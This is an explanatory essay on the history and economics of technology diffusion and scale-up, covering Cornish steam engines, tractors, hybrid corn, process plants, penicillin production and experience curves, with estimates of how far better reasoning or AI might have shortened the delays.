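Nuvolari gives several reasons why rivals shared what they knew. No theory could predict how well an engine would perform, so comparing many engines was the best way to find a good design. Cornish investors usually held shares in several mines, so they cared about how well engines performed on average. Engineers worked for one mine after another, and a high published duty helped them get the next job. The long quarrel with Boulton and Watt had also put people off patents. Cornwall had perhaps the most active steam engineers in Britain, but they took out only 14 of the country's 873 steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852.

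The sharing probably did speed up progress, but we can't tell from the Cornish record by how much. High-pressure steam came into use at almost the same time as the reports began, and would have raised duty on its own. Coal also cost more in Cornwall than in most mining districts, so engineers there had more reason to save it. The gains also depended on how many new engines the mines were ordering. When copper mining declined after the 1850s, the average duty slowly fell, even though the reports continued until 1904.

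News of the Cornish fuel savings quickly reached engineers elsewhere and was widely discussed, but Lancashire mills went on using Watt's low-pressure engine (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009, *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*). Their coal was cheap, so they had less to gain from saving it. By contrast, Trevithick's other high-pressure engine, which had no condenser, cost less to install than Watt's but burned about 25 per cent more coal, according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*.

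### When steam shows in the growth figures

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, assembled figures for the power sources of British industry and for the yearly cost of steam power in a Manchester textile mill:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
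| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907–10 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine in a mine, because no mill used one then. Steam power did not catch up with water power until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, and its cost to mill owners had not fallen since 1800.

To estimate steam's contribution to labour productivity growth from these figures, Crafts multiplied the growth in steam horsepower per worker by steam's share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, that was 3.9 per cent a year times 2.2 per cent, or about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. He then added the saving from cheaper power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year over the forty years.

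With railways included, steam added 0.01 points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, 0.38 from 1850 to 1870 and 0.21 after that. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version, puts the peak about 100 years after Watt's invention, while the earlier paper put it about 80 years after. Both fit a peak between 1850 and 1870. Even the start of that period came nearly 140 years after the first working Newcomen engine.

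Locomotives contributed more to the peak than factory engines did, with railways supplying 0.26 of the 0.38 points. The contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870, when it averaged 0.14 points a year. The estimates leave out benefits to firms that neither owned nor paid for the engines, such as the gains from larger industrial towns. Crafts thinks these spillovers were negligible before 1850 and may have been much greater afterwards, so counting them would probably make the impact look even later.

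Someone with a good understanding of heat could probably have reasoned out the separate condenser in 1712. Smeaton's improvements came from varying the parts of a small model one at a time, which needed patience and a workshop but no new materials. Watt's engine was harder to build because its piston had to fit the cylinder closely. Watt did not build his first successful engine until 1775, around the time the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore large cylinders accurately. Until the early 1780s, only four ironworks in Britain could supply cast-iron cylinders.

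High-pressure steam involved both kinds of delay. Physicists did not explain why it saved fuel until around 1850, after Cornish engineers had spent decades learning by trial and error. If the engineers had known the theory from the start, they would have known what to aim for. But they also needed boilers that were safe at high pressure, and Crafts reports that high-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Having a drawing of that boiler earlier would have helped somewhat, but boilermakers would still have had to learn to make it reliably.

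### Tractors on American farms

American farmers owned about one million tractors in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. The real price of a mid-sized tractor was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

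Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether farmers' slow switch to tractors could be explained without ignorance, habit or a shortage of credit. Their model leaves out all three and lets farmers rent any machine or animal by the year. Each year, farmers choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses, labour and land. An important quantity in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. They estimated it at 5.5 between the services of tractors and horses, which makes them close substitutes. It was 1.7 between tractors and labour but only 1.1 between horses and labour, so farmers who kept their horses found it harder to save on labour.

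Tractor quality can be measured by comparing prices and specifications. Across 1,345 observations of models sold between 1920 and 1955, a tractor with rubber tyres, for instance, cost about 18 per cent more than an otherwise similar one without. By this measure, the average tractor more than doubled in quality, while the cost of a given amount of quality fell by about a third. These changes roughly cancelled out, so the price of a tractor hardly changed. Farm wages stayed flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

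Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduces the slow start and the rapid growth after 1940. With wages held at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality held at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, though the study gives no figure. On these numbers, design mattered more than wages, and most of the tractors would have been worth buying even at 1910 wages, provided they were as good as the later models.

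The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimated the elasticities from the ratio of tractor to horse services over the same years and chose other values so that the model matched the data in 1910 and 1960. Its predictions of things it was not fitted to are a better test. They have a respectable correlation of 0.73 with actual farm employment and 0.67 with land prices, but the model predicts that horses disappear faster after 1940 than they did. The model also takes the improvements in tractors as given, so it can show that farmers had good reason to wait for a better machine, but not why manufacturers took so long to build one.

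Farm size is the older explanation. A tractor is a large purchase, so it should pay only on a farm above some minimum acreage. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, point out that many early owners hired out their tractors to neighbours, and that farmers often took on more land after buying one. About a third of satisfied owners in Illinois in 1916 had expanded, by an average of 120 acres. Using state data from 1920 to 1959, and allowing for farm size and tractor adoption to affect each other, Olmstead and Rhode found that bigger farms explained about 8 per cent of the rise in adoption, measured as the logarithm of the odds that a farm had a tractor. Cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, explained another 22 per cent. They attributed most of the rest to general effects of time, which include both better tractors and better information, so the study can't separate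 the two.

Olmstead and Rhode also describe how horses stayed competitive as tractors spread. The real price of a horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and lower crop prices made feed cheaper. Manuelli and Seshadri found that holding horse prices at their 1910 level made almost no difference, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. But cheaper feed may still have helped horses compete, since feed was the larger expense.

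The most convincing rival explanation is that early tractors could do too few of the jobs on farms that grew row crops such as corn. The economist Daniel Gross argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (2017) that averaging tractor quality into one number hides this limitation, which he considers the main problem. The Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917, could plough and pull harvesting machines, but it sat too low and its wheels were in the wrong place for driving between rows of growing corn. A 1922 study found that tractors of this type could do 77 per cent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 per cent for row crops. A corn farm still needed four to six horses for the remaining operations, and five or six could run the whole farm. Buying a tractor might therefore replace one horse or none, which made it a poor investment at almost any price.

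In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor that could work in both row crops and small grains. Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties before and after it became common. Between 1925 and 1930, tractor ownership rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of farmland in wheat, but did not vary with the amount of corn. During the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. The result held after he allowed for farm size, debt, horses and distance from dealers. Gross estimates that 25.7 per cent more Midwestern farms would have had a tractor in 1930 if early tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country.

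This delay seems to have come from missing knowledge that somebody could have supplied sooner. Manufacturers knew by the end of the 1910s that farmers wanted an all-purpose tractor, but a Harvester engineer recalled that nobody had much idea how to start designing one. It needed higher clearance, adjustable wheels and a shaft to power other implements, none of which seems to have required a new material. Harvester's executives nevertheless voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, and it survived only because the company's president had set some money aside. A good design drawing in 1917 might have saved most of the eight years it took to arrive at the Farmall, Harvester's all-purpose tractor.

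Other improvements depended more on experience with the machines. Roy Bainer, an early tractor owner who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that before air filters improved, his machines lost power and needed a valve job within a year. An engineer might have foreseen the dust, but would still have needed a season or two in the field to find out which filter lasted.

### Hybrid corn, state by state

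Hybrid corn is a rare case in which the data separate the wait for a suitable product from the wait for people to accept it. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn. D. F. Jones had developed the double cross, the basis of the commercial seed, by 1918. Breeders still had to adapt the seed to each area, because a hybrid that did well in Iowa might be useless in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different.

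Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each state and in smaller districts. If *P* is that share in year *t*,

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

where *K* is now the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope *b* measures how fast farmers took up the seed, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. For the starting date, Griliches used the year in which hybrids reached 10 per cent of the acreage, as a sign that good seed was on sale. His own later account, Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gives dates and ceilings for different regions. A slope of 1 means that adoption rose from 12 to 88 per cent of the ceiling in four years, and a slope of 0.5 that it took eight. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from his estimates that the rise from 10 to 90 per cent took between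 4 and 12 years. The fastest areas were in and around Iowa and the slowest in the South, which gives roughly this split:

| Area | From the double cross to 10% of acreage | From 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois | 18 years (1936) | about 4 years | close to 100% |
| Parts of Alabama and Georgia | over 30 years (after 1948) | up to about 12 years | about 70–80% |

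In both areas, most of the delay came before suitable seed was widely available. The South started at least 12 years later, while its slower acceptance added at most about eight. The start dates include some time for acceptance, because farmers had to accept the seed before it could cover a tenth of the land. As a check, Griliches looked up when hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials. Those dates put the districts in nearly the same order as the start dates, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how many years separated them.

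Even the delay in acceptance was only partly due to farmers' attitudes. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere, but a 15 per cent gain was 7.5 bushels an acre on land that produced 50 bushels and only 3 on land that produced 20. Farmers also took longer to notice the smaller gain because yields varied with the weather. Almost none of them planted their whole acreage with hybrids the first time. Yield and corn acreage per farm explained much of the difference in how quickly areas adopted hybrids, whereas measures of living standards did not explain the differences between states.

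Sociologists had stressed the education and personality of individual farmers. Griliches accepted that these might determine which farmers in a district adopted hybrid corn first, but he doubted that they varied enough between regions to matter. He admitted that he couldn't easily distinguish poor corn areas from areas where the people were poor, since the two mostly coincided. The western edge of the Corn Belt was an exception. Farmers there were not especially poor, but their yields were low and unreliable, and they too adopted hybrids slowly. In western Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at about 30 to 60 per cent of the acreage.

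The longer wait for seed had several causes. Seed companies went first to the places with the most corn to plant, where they could expect the largest profits. Public research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started breeding early, so hybrids spread north sooner. Most southern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s, and some south-eastern states hindered private seed companies.

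With better knowledge of genetics, breeders would have known which lines to cross and avoided many failures. But they would still have needed several generations of inbreeding to produce the parent lines, then more seasons to test the crosses in local fields. With one corn crop a year, even breeders who had a perfect plan in 1918 would have taken much of a decade to produce a proven variety. Better knowledge could probably have shortened the 18 years in Iowa by less than half. In Alabama, starting to breed earlier would have saved more time than knowing more about genetics.

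## Process engineering: from a laboratory sample to reliable production

An invention worth buying may still exist only as a few grams in a laboratory. Process engineering is the work of making it reliably and cheaply at industrial scale. The reason this can take years is clearest in chemicals and medicines, where a recipe that works in a flask often fails in a large tank.

### Why a flask is a poor guide to a plant

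A reaction gives off heat in proportion to the volume of material, but the heat has to leave through the walls. If a vessel gets wider but keeps its shape, its volume grows with the cube of its width and its wall area with the square. An 8,000-litre tank is 20 times as wide as a one-litre flask of the same shape, so each square centimetre of its wall must carry 20 times as much heat. A chemist can cool the flask by standing it in cold water, while the tank may need cooling coils or a slower reaction. If the reaction produces heat faster than it can escape, the material gets hotter, which usually speeds up the reaction and produces heat even faster.

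Mixing also gets harder. A stirrer blends the contents of a flask in a second or two but may need a minute or more in a large tank. Meanwhile, part of the tank can become too acidic or run short of oxygen, and the yield falls.

Impurities cause trouble that a short laboratory run may not reveal. Many plants separate the unreacted material from the product and send it back to the start, in a recycle stream. Suppose that each pass brings in one unit of an impurity that doesn't react, and that the operators bleed off a fraction *p* of the recycle stream to stop it accumulating. After *k* passes, the amount in circulation is

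(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / *p*

which levels off at 1/*p*. If the operators bleed off 2 per cent, the plant ends up with 50 units of the impurity, but after ten passes it has only about 9. A chemist who ran the loop ten times would see less than a fifth of the final level, which might be enough to ruin a catalyst or corrode a pipe.

Solids are harder to predict than liquids and gases. Powders and slurries clog pipes, settle, cake and wear away valves, and their behavior changes with grain size and moisture. Wear can take months to show, but a bench experiment may last only a few hours.

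Chemical firms therefore usually enlarge a process in steps. Chemists first get the reaction to work on the bench. Engineers may then build a pilot plant, a small version that links the main units together, and sometimes a demonstration plant close to commercial size. The full plant comes last. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, give the time that firms spent on each stage for a sample of 44 North American plants:

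| Stage | Average (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition (site, layout, main equipment) | 14 | 0–54 |
| Detailed engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

The averages add up to seven and a half years, but projects took less time because builders usually started before engineers had finished half the design. Pilot work falls mostly within the first two stages. Some plants in the sample were standard and needed no research, so a new process probably spent more than 25 months in development.

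Firms disagreed about pilot plants. Even a small one is expensive, and some firms went straight from the laboratory to a full-size plant whenever they could. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between using pilot plants and how well projects turned out, but the firms' records had gaps, so this is weak evidence that pilot plants are useless.

### Why new plants disappoint

The RAND team wanted to know why the first plant of its kind so often cost more and produced less than its designers had promised. Thirty-four oil, chemical, minerals and engineering firms gave the team confidential data, about 400 items for each plant. The firms had built most of the plants in the 1970s to make products such as refined fuels, chlorine compounds and the raw materials for plastics.

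Cost estimates made during research averaged 49 per cent of the plant's eventual cost. The average rose to 78 per cent for estimates made at the end of project definition and 93 per cent for those made when engineering was nearly complete. These figures exclude the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes and changes in planned capacity. Much of the extra cost came from problems engineers discovered during the project, such as an impurity that needed another unit to remove it.

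Merrow and colleagues used 106 cost estimates from 40 plants to find what predicted the estimates' errors. For each tenth of the investment that went into steps nobody had used commercially, the share of the final cost that the estimate covered fell by about 3 percentage points. Each point on a six-point scale of impurity problems lowered that share by another 2 points. For a plant with half its investment in new steps and the worst impurity problems, the share would therefore have been about 25 points lower than for a plant with neither. Vague plans for the site and equipment also made the estimates less accurate.

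To measure performance, they took output in the second six months after start-up as a percentage of what the plant was designed to produce. The average for 43 plants was 72 per cent. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent and the rest 66 per cent. Their equation for output is

output = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*

where *N* is the number of new steps, *W* is the difficulty of handling waste on a scale of 0 to 5, and *S* is 1 for plants that mainly process solids and 0 for the others. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that engineers knew from earlier plants. These equations give the flows of energy and material through each unit, and engineers use them to choose the size of every piece of equipment. If the first of ten steps is new, a mistake about what comes out of it can make the next nine units the wrong size.

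The equation predicts 39 per cent of design output for a solids-processing plant with three new steps, moderate waste problems (*W* = 2) and a quarter of its balances known. It predicts 91 per cent for a liquids-processing plant with the same waste problems, one new step and 70 per cent of its balances known. Solids plants in the sample averaged 49 per cent of design output, compared with 84 per cent for the others. Engineers knew only about a quarter of the solids plants' balances from experience, and Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the theory of how solids behave was too primitive to supply the rest.

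The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in output, but that figure probably overstates its accuracy. The RAND team chose four variables from a long list to fit 43 plants, and didn't test the equation on other plants. Company engineers also rated the development problems after they knew how each plant had performed, so they may have remembered more trouble at the plants that did badly. The broad pattern is still believable, because unproven steps and missing process data also predicted poor results when the team looked at them separately.

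If an AI could calculate all the flows in the solids plant as accurately as engineers know them from a working one, the equation's prediction of its output would rise from 39 to 64 per cent, still well short of the plant's design. The real gain could be smaller, since a plant whose flows are already known also tends to have familiar equipment and operators who have run something like it before.

### Penicillin from 1928 to mass supply

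In 1928 the London bacteriologist Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it, and he named its active substance penicillin. He published the finding in 1929 but could not purify the substance, which broke down easily. Nobody made progress in isolating it for the next decade (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). Fleming sent samples of the mould to anyone who asked, but researchers had largely given up on finding drugs against bacteria, and regained interest only after the success of the sulfa drugs in the mid-1930s.

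Fleming's assistants could dissolve penicillin in a solvent but could not recover it. At Oxford, where Howard Florey assembled a team in 1939, the biochemist Norman Heatley reasoned that if penicillin moved from acidic water into a solvent, it might move back into alkaline water. It did. The idea was quite simple, and somebody could have had it ten years earlier. Heatley's colleague Ernst Chain then used freeze-drying, a recent Swedish technique, to turn the solution into a powder.

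The Oxford team cured infected mice with penicillin in May 1940. Mass supply came about four years after this first usable sample and about sixteen years after Fleming's discovery. In February 1941 the team treated an Oxford policeman who had a severe infection. He improved within a day, but the penicillin ran out and he died a few weeks later.

Florey and Heatley took the problem to the United States that summer. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, the mould expert Andrew Moyer added corn steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, to the liquid in which the mould grew. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, this raised the yield tenfold, and adding milk sugar then doubled it. The laboratory routinely tried the liquor in its experiments because it was looking for new uses for it, not because anyone had deduced that it would work.

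The mould still grew as a mat on top of shallow liquid, so more penicillin meant more surface. A plant in Toronto later filled 200,000 bottles with it. To use deep tanks, producers had to blow air through the liquid and keep the mould growing below the surface, but the first attempts yielded only 3 or 4 Oxford units per millilitre, compared with 20 in shallow dishes. (The unit measures how strongly a sample stops bacteria from growing, and treating one patient took about a million.)

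Producers therefore needed a different mould. The Peoria laboratory collected samples from around the world, some of them through the US Army, and found the best one on a cantaloupe from a local market in 1943. *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum* describes a similar survey of moulds from soil and food, in which nearly all the strains made some penicillin but very few came close to the best ones in use. Researchers exposed the cantaloupe mould to X-rays, then exposed one of the resulting mutants to ultraviolet light, and kept the best producers. Yields rose from about 150 milligrams per litre to 300 and then 550. The mutations were random, so researchers could find the good ones only by testing.

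In October 1942 a London firm delivered 680 litres of raw brew containing 6.1 million units, so each patient needed about 110 litres. The best of the later mutants produced enough for one patient in roughly one litre, before losses in purification.

Some of the knowledge needed for deep tanks already existed. Firms were growing other moulds in large vats, and Pfizer, a small New York company, had made citric acid from a mould since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. When engineers blew air through the corn steep liquor used for penicillin, it foamed badly until they found an additive that prevented this. They also had to keep the tanks sterile, because some airborne bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin, and contamination could now spoil a whole tank instead of one bottle.

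Pfizer's managers had good reasons to hesitate. The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers* says that vice-president John Smith worried that penicillin might not survive storage, or that a competitor would find a cheaper method after Pfizer had spent millions. In August 1943 the company opened a 7,600-litre pilot tank, which soon supplied half its output. It bought a nearby ice factory in September, converted it in five months, and opened the full plant on 1 March 1944. The Chemical Engineer dates the purchase to early 1943. If so, the work may have taken about a year.

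American supply then grew very quickly. The annual totals below come from HistoryNet, and the monthly rate for June 1944 comes from Bonello. Bonello puts the total made by June 1943 at 400 million units, while other accounts put production in the first half of 1943 alone at 800 million.

| Date | American supply | Patients, at a million units each |
|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | | 1 |
| End of 1942 | | under 100 |
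| First half of 1943 | 0.4–0.8 billion units | 400–800 |
| All of 1943 | 21 billion units | 21,000 |
| June 1944 | about 100 billion units a month | 100,000 a month |
| All of 1944 | 1,633 billion units | 1.6 million |
| 1945 | 7,052 billion units | 7 million |

The spring of 1944 is a better date for the mass supply of penicillin than September 1943. Gaynes writes that there was enough for the Allied forces by that September, but production in all of 1943 came to only 21,000 courses of treatment.

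For roughly ten of the sixteen years, hardly anyone worked on the drug. Researchers and engineers then spent four years working out how to purify and produce it, and building the first large tank plant took between five months and a year. Some of the four years went on persuading people. British drug companies turned Florey down, and in 1941 the director of a Toronto laboratory refused to build a plant because he expected chemists to synthesise penicillin soon, much as a farmer might put off buying a tractor to wait for next year's model.

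Once the American government was convinced, it gave producers priority for equipment, paid for six plants and let competitors share what they learned. More than twenty companies took part, and *Alexander Fleming* credits the free exchange of technical information with speeding up production. The same work would probably have taken longer in peacetime.

Later producers show how much a working method helped. Australia decided to make penicillin in mid-1943, sent two officers to visit American plants and collect cultures, and was supplying its troops with penicillin made in bottles by December. An Australian team finished studying deep tanks in America in March 1945, then spent 1946 and 1947 practising with 45-litre tanks, and its first two large ones began operating in 1948. So even with a proven design and American plants to visit, the change from bottles to deep tanks took about three years,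 though the work was less urgent once the war ended.

### Automated laboratories

Laboratories can now automate much of the repetitive testing that the penicillin researchers did by hand. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders, and software analyses the results and chooses what to try next. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) report in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* that the lab handles 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person and made 41 new materials in 17 days.

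The A-Lab was fast, but many of the materials it made were probably not new. In 2024 a group of chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined its data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the supposed successes were known compounds. The computer predictions were for crystals in which each kind of atom has its own regular place, but in a real furnace similar atoms often swap places. The A-Lab's software then matched the measurements to the predicted crystals. Faster testing would not have fixed the error, which lay in how the software interpreted the tests.

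Shin and colleagues hope that laboratories that plan and run their own experiments will speed up discovery by a factor of 10 to 100. This projection covers only discovery, and its most believable part is the time saved between experiments. A search for a new material can involve more than ten facilities and months of arranging who does what, and software could shorten the arranging without any better understanding of chemistry. Shin and colleagues also point out that some samples are irreplaceable and some experiments can't be undone, so an automated laboratory can't always learn by failing quickly.

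Even when a new material works as claimed, engineers must still scale up its production. They can learn little from a few grams of powder about how a recycle stream will behave or how fast a valve will wear out. If the plants in the RAND study had needed no research and development, the other stages would still have averaged 65 months in total. Faster discovery may mainly give engineers more candidates to test in the same pilot plants.

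### Skill at the bench

People also learn things in laboratories that they don't write down. For *Beyond the Desk* (2026), Hou, Cheng and colleagues interviewed twelve scientists about AI, mostly at their workplaces. The scientists used it mainly for computer work such as programming and planning, although a few had also asked it for help building apparatus or fixing hardware. One reason they didn't use it more for hands-on work was the amount of work a mistake could ruin. A neuroscientist who implants sensors in rats spends six months training the animals, three months building the devices and at least eight hours on each operation, so one piece of bad advice could waste most of a year.

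Several also doubted that AI could match skills they found hard to put into words. A robotics researcher couldn't describe her robot's movements well enough for ChatGPT to find the fault. One company considered automating how it places fragile lab-grown tissue under a microscope but kept doing it by hand. A person can recover from a dropped pipette without having planned for it. The laboratory might also perform some tasks only once, so building a machine for them would be wasted effort.

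Hou and colleagues interviewed a small, mostly junior group of scientists about what they believed, and did not measure how well AI performed. Some of the obstacles are also simpler than tacit skill, and better equipment could solve them. Clean rooms ban phones, Wi-Fi can disturb brain recordings, and people in dirty gloves can't type. Several of the scientists wanted a camera to record how experienced colleagues worked, which could preserve some of those colleagues' knowledge.

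The penicillin story suggests that this kind of skill matters but can be transferred. Heatley stayed in Peoria for six months to work on growing the mould. A yeast company in Delft, in the occupied Netherlands, began with Fleming's 1929 paper and a collection of moulds. It later obtained a Swiss article on the Allied methods, and by July 1944 it was producing penicillin in milk bottles. Gaynes reports that the staff didn't know for certain it was penicillin until they compared it with an English sample after the war. The company managed without a visit from Oxford or Peoria, probably because it already knew how to grow microbes in bulk.

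### How much of scale-up could be computed

Heat and mixing in a tank of ordinary liquid follow known equations, so engineers can simulate them before building anything. They can also easily calculate how a known impurity will accumulate. An AI that did this well could rule out bad designs and would often reduce the work left for the pilot plant. It would have more trouble with an impurity that nobody had noticed, or with a powder whose behaviour depends on how damp it is. For those problems, engineers still need to build and test repeatedly with real material, and for slow corrosion a single test cycle may take months.

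A capable AI in 1929 could probably have suggested Heatley's method for extracting penicillin, and perhaps tanks like those used for other moulds. It could not have worked out that the best strain was on a melon in Peoria, or which random mutation would double the yield. Today's biologists can read and edit a mould's genes, which would make the search more directed, but they would still have to grow the candidates. A reasonable guess is that better reasoning would have saved one or two of the four years of development. It could also have saved the idle decade, but only if someone had acted on the advice.

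For a process plant, AI may save the most time in design. Project definition and detailed engineering averaged 34 months in the RAND sample, and much of that work consists of calculations and drawings. If AI cut that time by three-quarters and halved the time spent on research, the stages would total about 52 months instead of 90. Construction and start-up would account for 31 of those 52 months. Better process data could also shorten start-up, and might help even more if it prevented a plant from running at half its capacity for years.

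Skipping the analysis to save time ends up delaying the project. Merrow and colleagues found that managers had rushed the beginning of several of the projects with the longest delays.

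## Learning that comes from producing

A plant that has got past its start-up troubles usually keeps getting cheaper to run, and the cost of a product can go on falling for decades as an industry makes more of it. Economists draw this as an experience curve, which plots unit cost against cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. The usual formula comes from Theodore Wright, who studied American aircraft factories in the 1930s:

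*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *C*(*x*) is the cost of a unit once a firm or industry has made *x* of them, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls. The learning rate, the fraction saved each time cumulative production doubles, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). Wright's aircraft had a learning rate of about 20 per cent, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first aircraft costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the thousandth about $10,800. Reducing the cost by a further 20 per cent would then take another thousand aircraft.

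The curve is measured in units produced rather than years, so the delay depends on how fast sales grow. If cumulative production grows by 25 per cent a year, it doubles about every three years.

Planners apply the curve to machines nobody has sold yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to project the cost of magnets and lasers for fusion plants. But according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the curve holds only once a product is on the market, and costs may rise before that, as cost estimates did for the chemical plants in the RAND study.

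### Why the curve can't identify a cause

Growing industries build bigger plants, and a bigger plant can make each unit more cheaply even if nobody has learned anything. Research and better machines from other industries also lower costs over time. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) point out that firms spend heavily at the start on training, extra engineers and getting equipment running, so a large part of what looks like free learning is the return on that spending.

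The data usually can't separate these causes, because production in a successful industry tends to grow by a similar percentage each year. As *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains, cumulative production then grows exponentially too, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage every year also falls by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles.

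Lower prices also attract more buyers, so falling costs can cause rising production. The economist William Nordhaus put both problems into a simple model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out. Suppose costs fall by a fraction *a* each year for reasons unrelated to production, and also fall with experience according to the true exponent *b*. Demand would grow by *d* a year at a constant price, and each 1 per cent cut in price adds *e* per cent to sales. Anyone who fits an experience curve to this industry will measure an exponent of

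(*a* + *bd*) / (*ae* + *d*)

Now suppose there is no learning, so *b* is zero, while *a* is 5 per cent, *d* is 10 per cent and *e* is 1. Costs fall by 5 per cent a year and sales grow by 15 per cent, so the measured exponent is one third. That implies a learning rate of 21 per cent, slightly higher than Wright's, even though none of the fall in costs came from learning.

### Wartime production

The classic example of learning by doing is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour needed for each ship fell steeply, and in 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the drop to what workers and managers had learned from building the earlier ones.

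Peter Thompson later collected better figures on the yards' equipment for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001). According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning by doing, and that output per worker rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Quality also declined as the yards sped up, so part of the apparent learning came from worse workmanship. Earlier studies had reported that yards quickly forgot what they learned, but Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) found much less forgetting and possibly none.

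Lafond and colleagues used the war to separate the effects of experience and time on costs across hundreds of products. The armed forces mostly ordered what they needed for the fighting, so falling costs had little effect on orders. Output also rose steeply and then levelled off or dropped, instead of growing by a steady percentage. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

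For each set of data, they estimated how much cost fell with a product's own cumulative production and how much it fell with time regardless of production:

| Wartime data | Average fall per month | Saving per doubling, after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit (152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles) | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
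| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

So experience and time each explain roughly half of the fall. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also had to guess how many units firms had made before the war, but no plausible guess raised the share due to time above about 70 per cent.

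"Time" covers anything that lowered costs independently of a product's own output. In the labour data it accounted for a fall of more than 2 per cent a month, far faster than peacetime technical progress, so it probably includes new machinery of the kind Thompson found in the shipyards. "Experience" is just as broad, since it includes any research a firm did because it was making the product. The study therefore supports the view that larger orders bring costs down sooner, but it can't show how much of the saving came from practice on the factory floor.

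### What a car plant learned and where it kept it

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows nearly 200,000 cars through an American assembly plant over one production year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and organised the workers into teams, so almost everyone had to learn the work again. Software recorded problems at several hundred points on the line. The plant improved over the year, and new equipment can't explain this because the machinery stayed the same.

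When volume production began, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. Defects halved with every tenfold increase in cumulative production, and accounting for the passage of time did not weaken this relationship. Independent inspections of finished cars showed a similar improvement, so workers had not simply stopped reporting problems.

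A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers had spent one week watching the line, yet from the start they made slightly fewer defects than the first shift was making at the time. If the knowledge had been mainly in the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with many more defects. Absences also had little effect on defects. The same workstations tended to cause trouble on both shifts, which also suggests that the cause was often the station rather than the worker.

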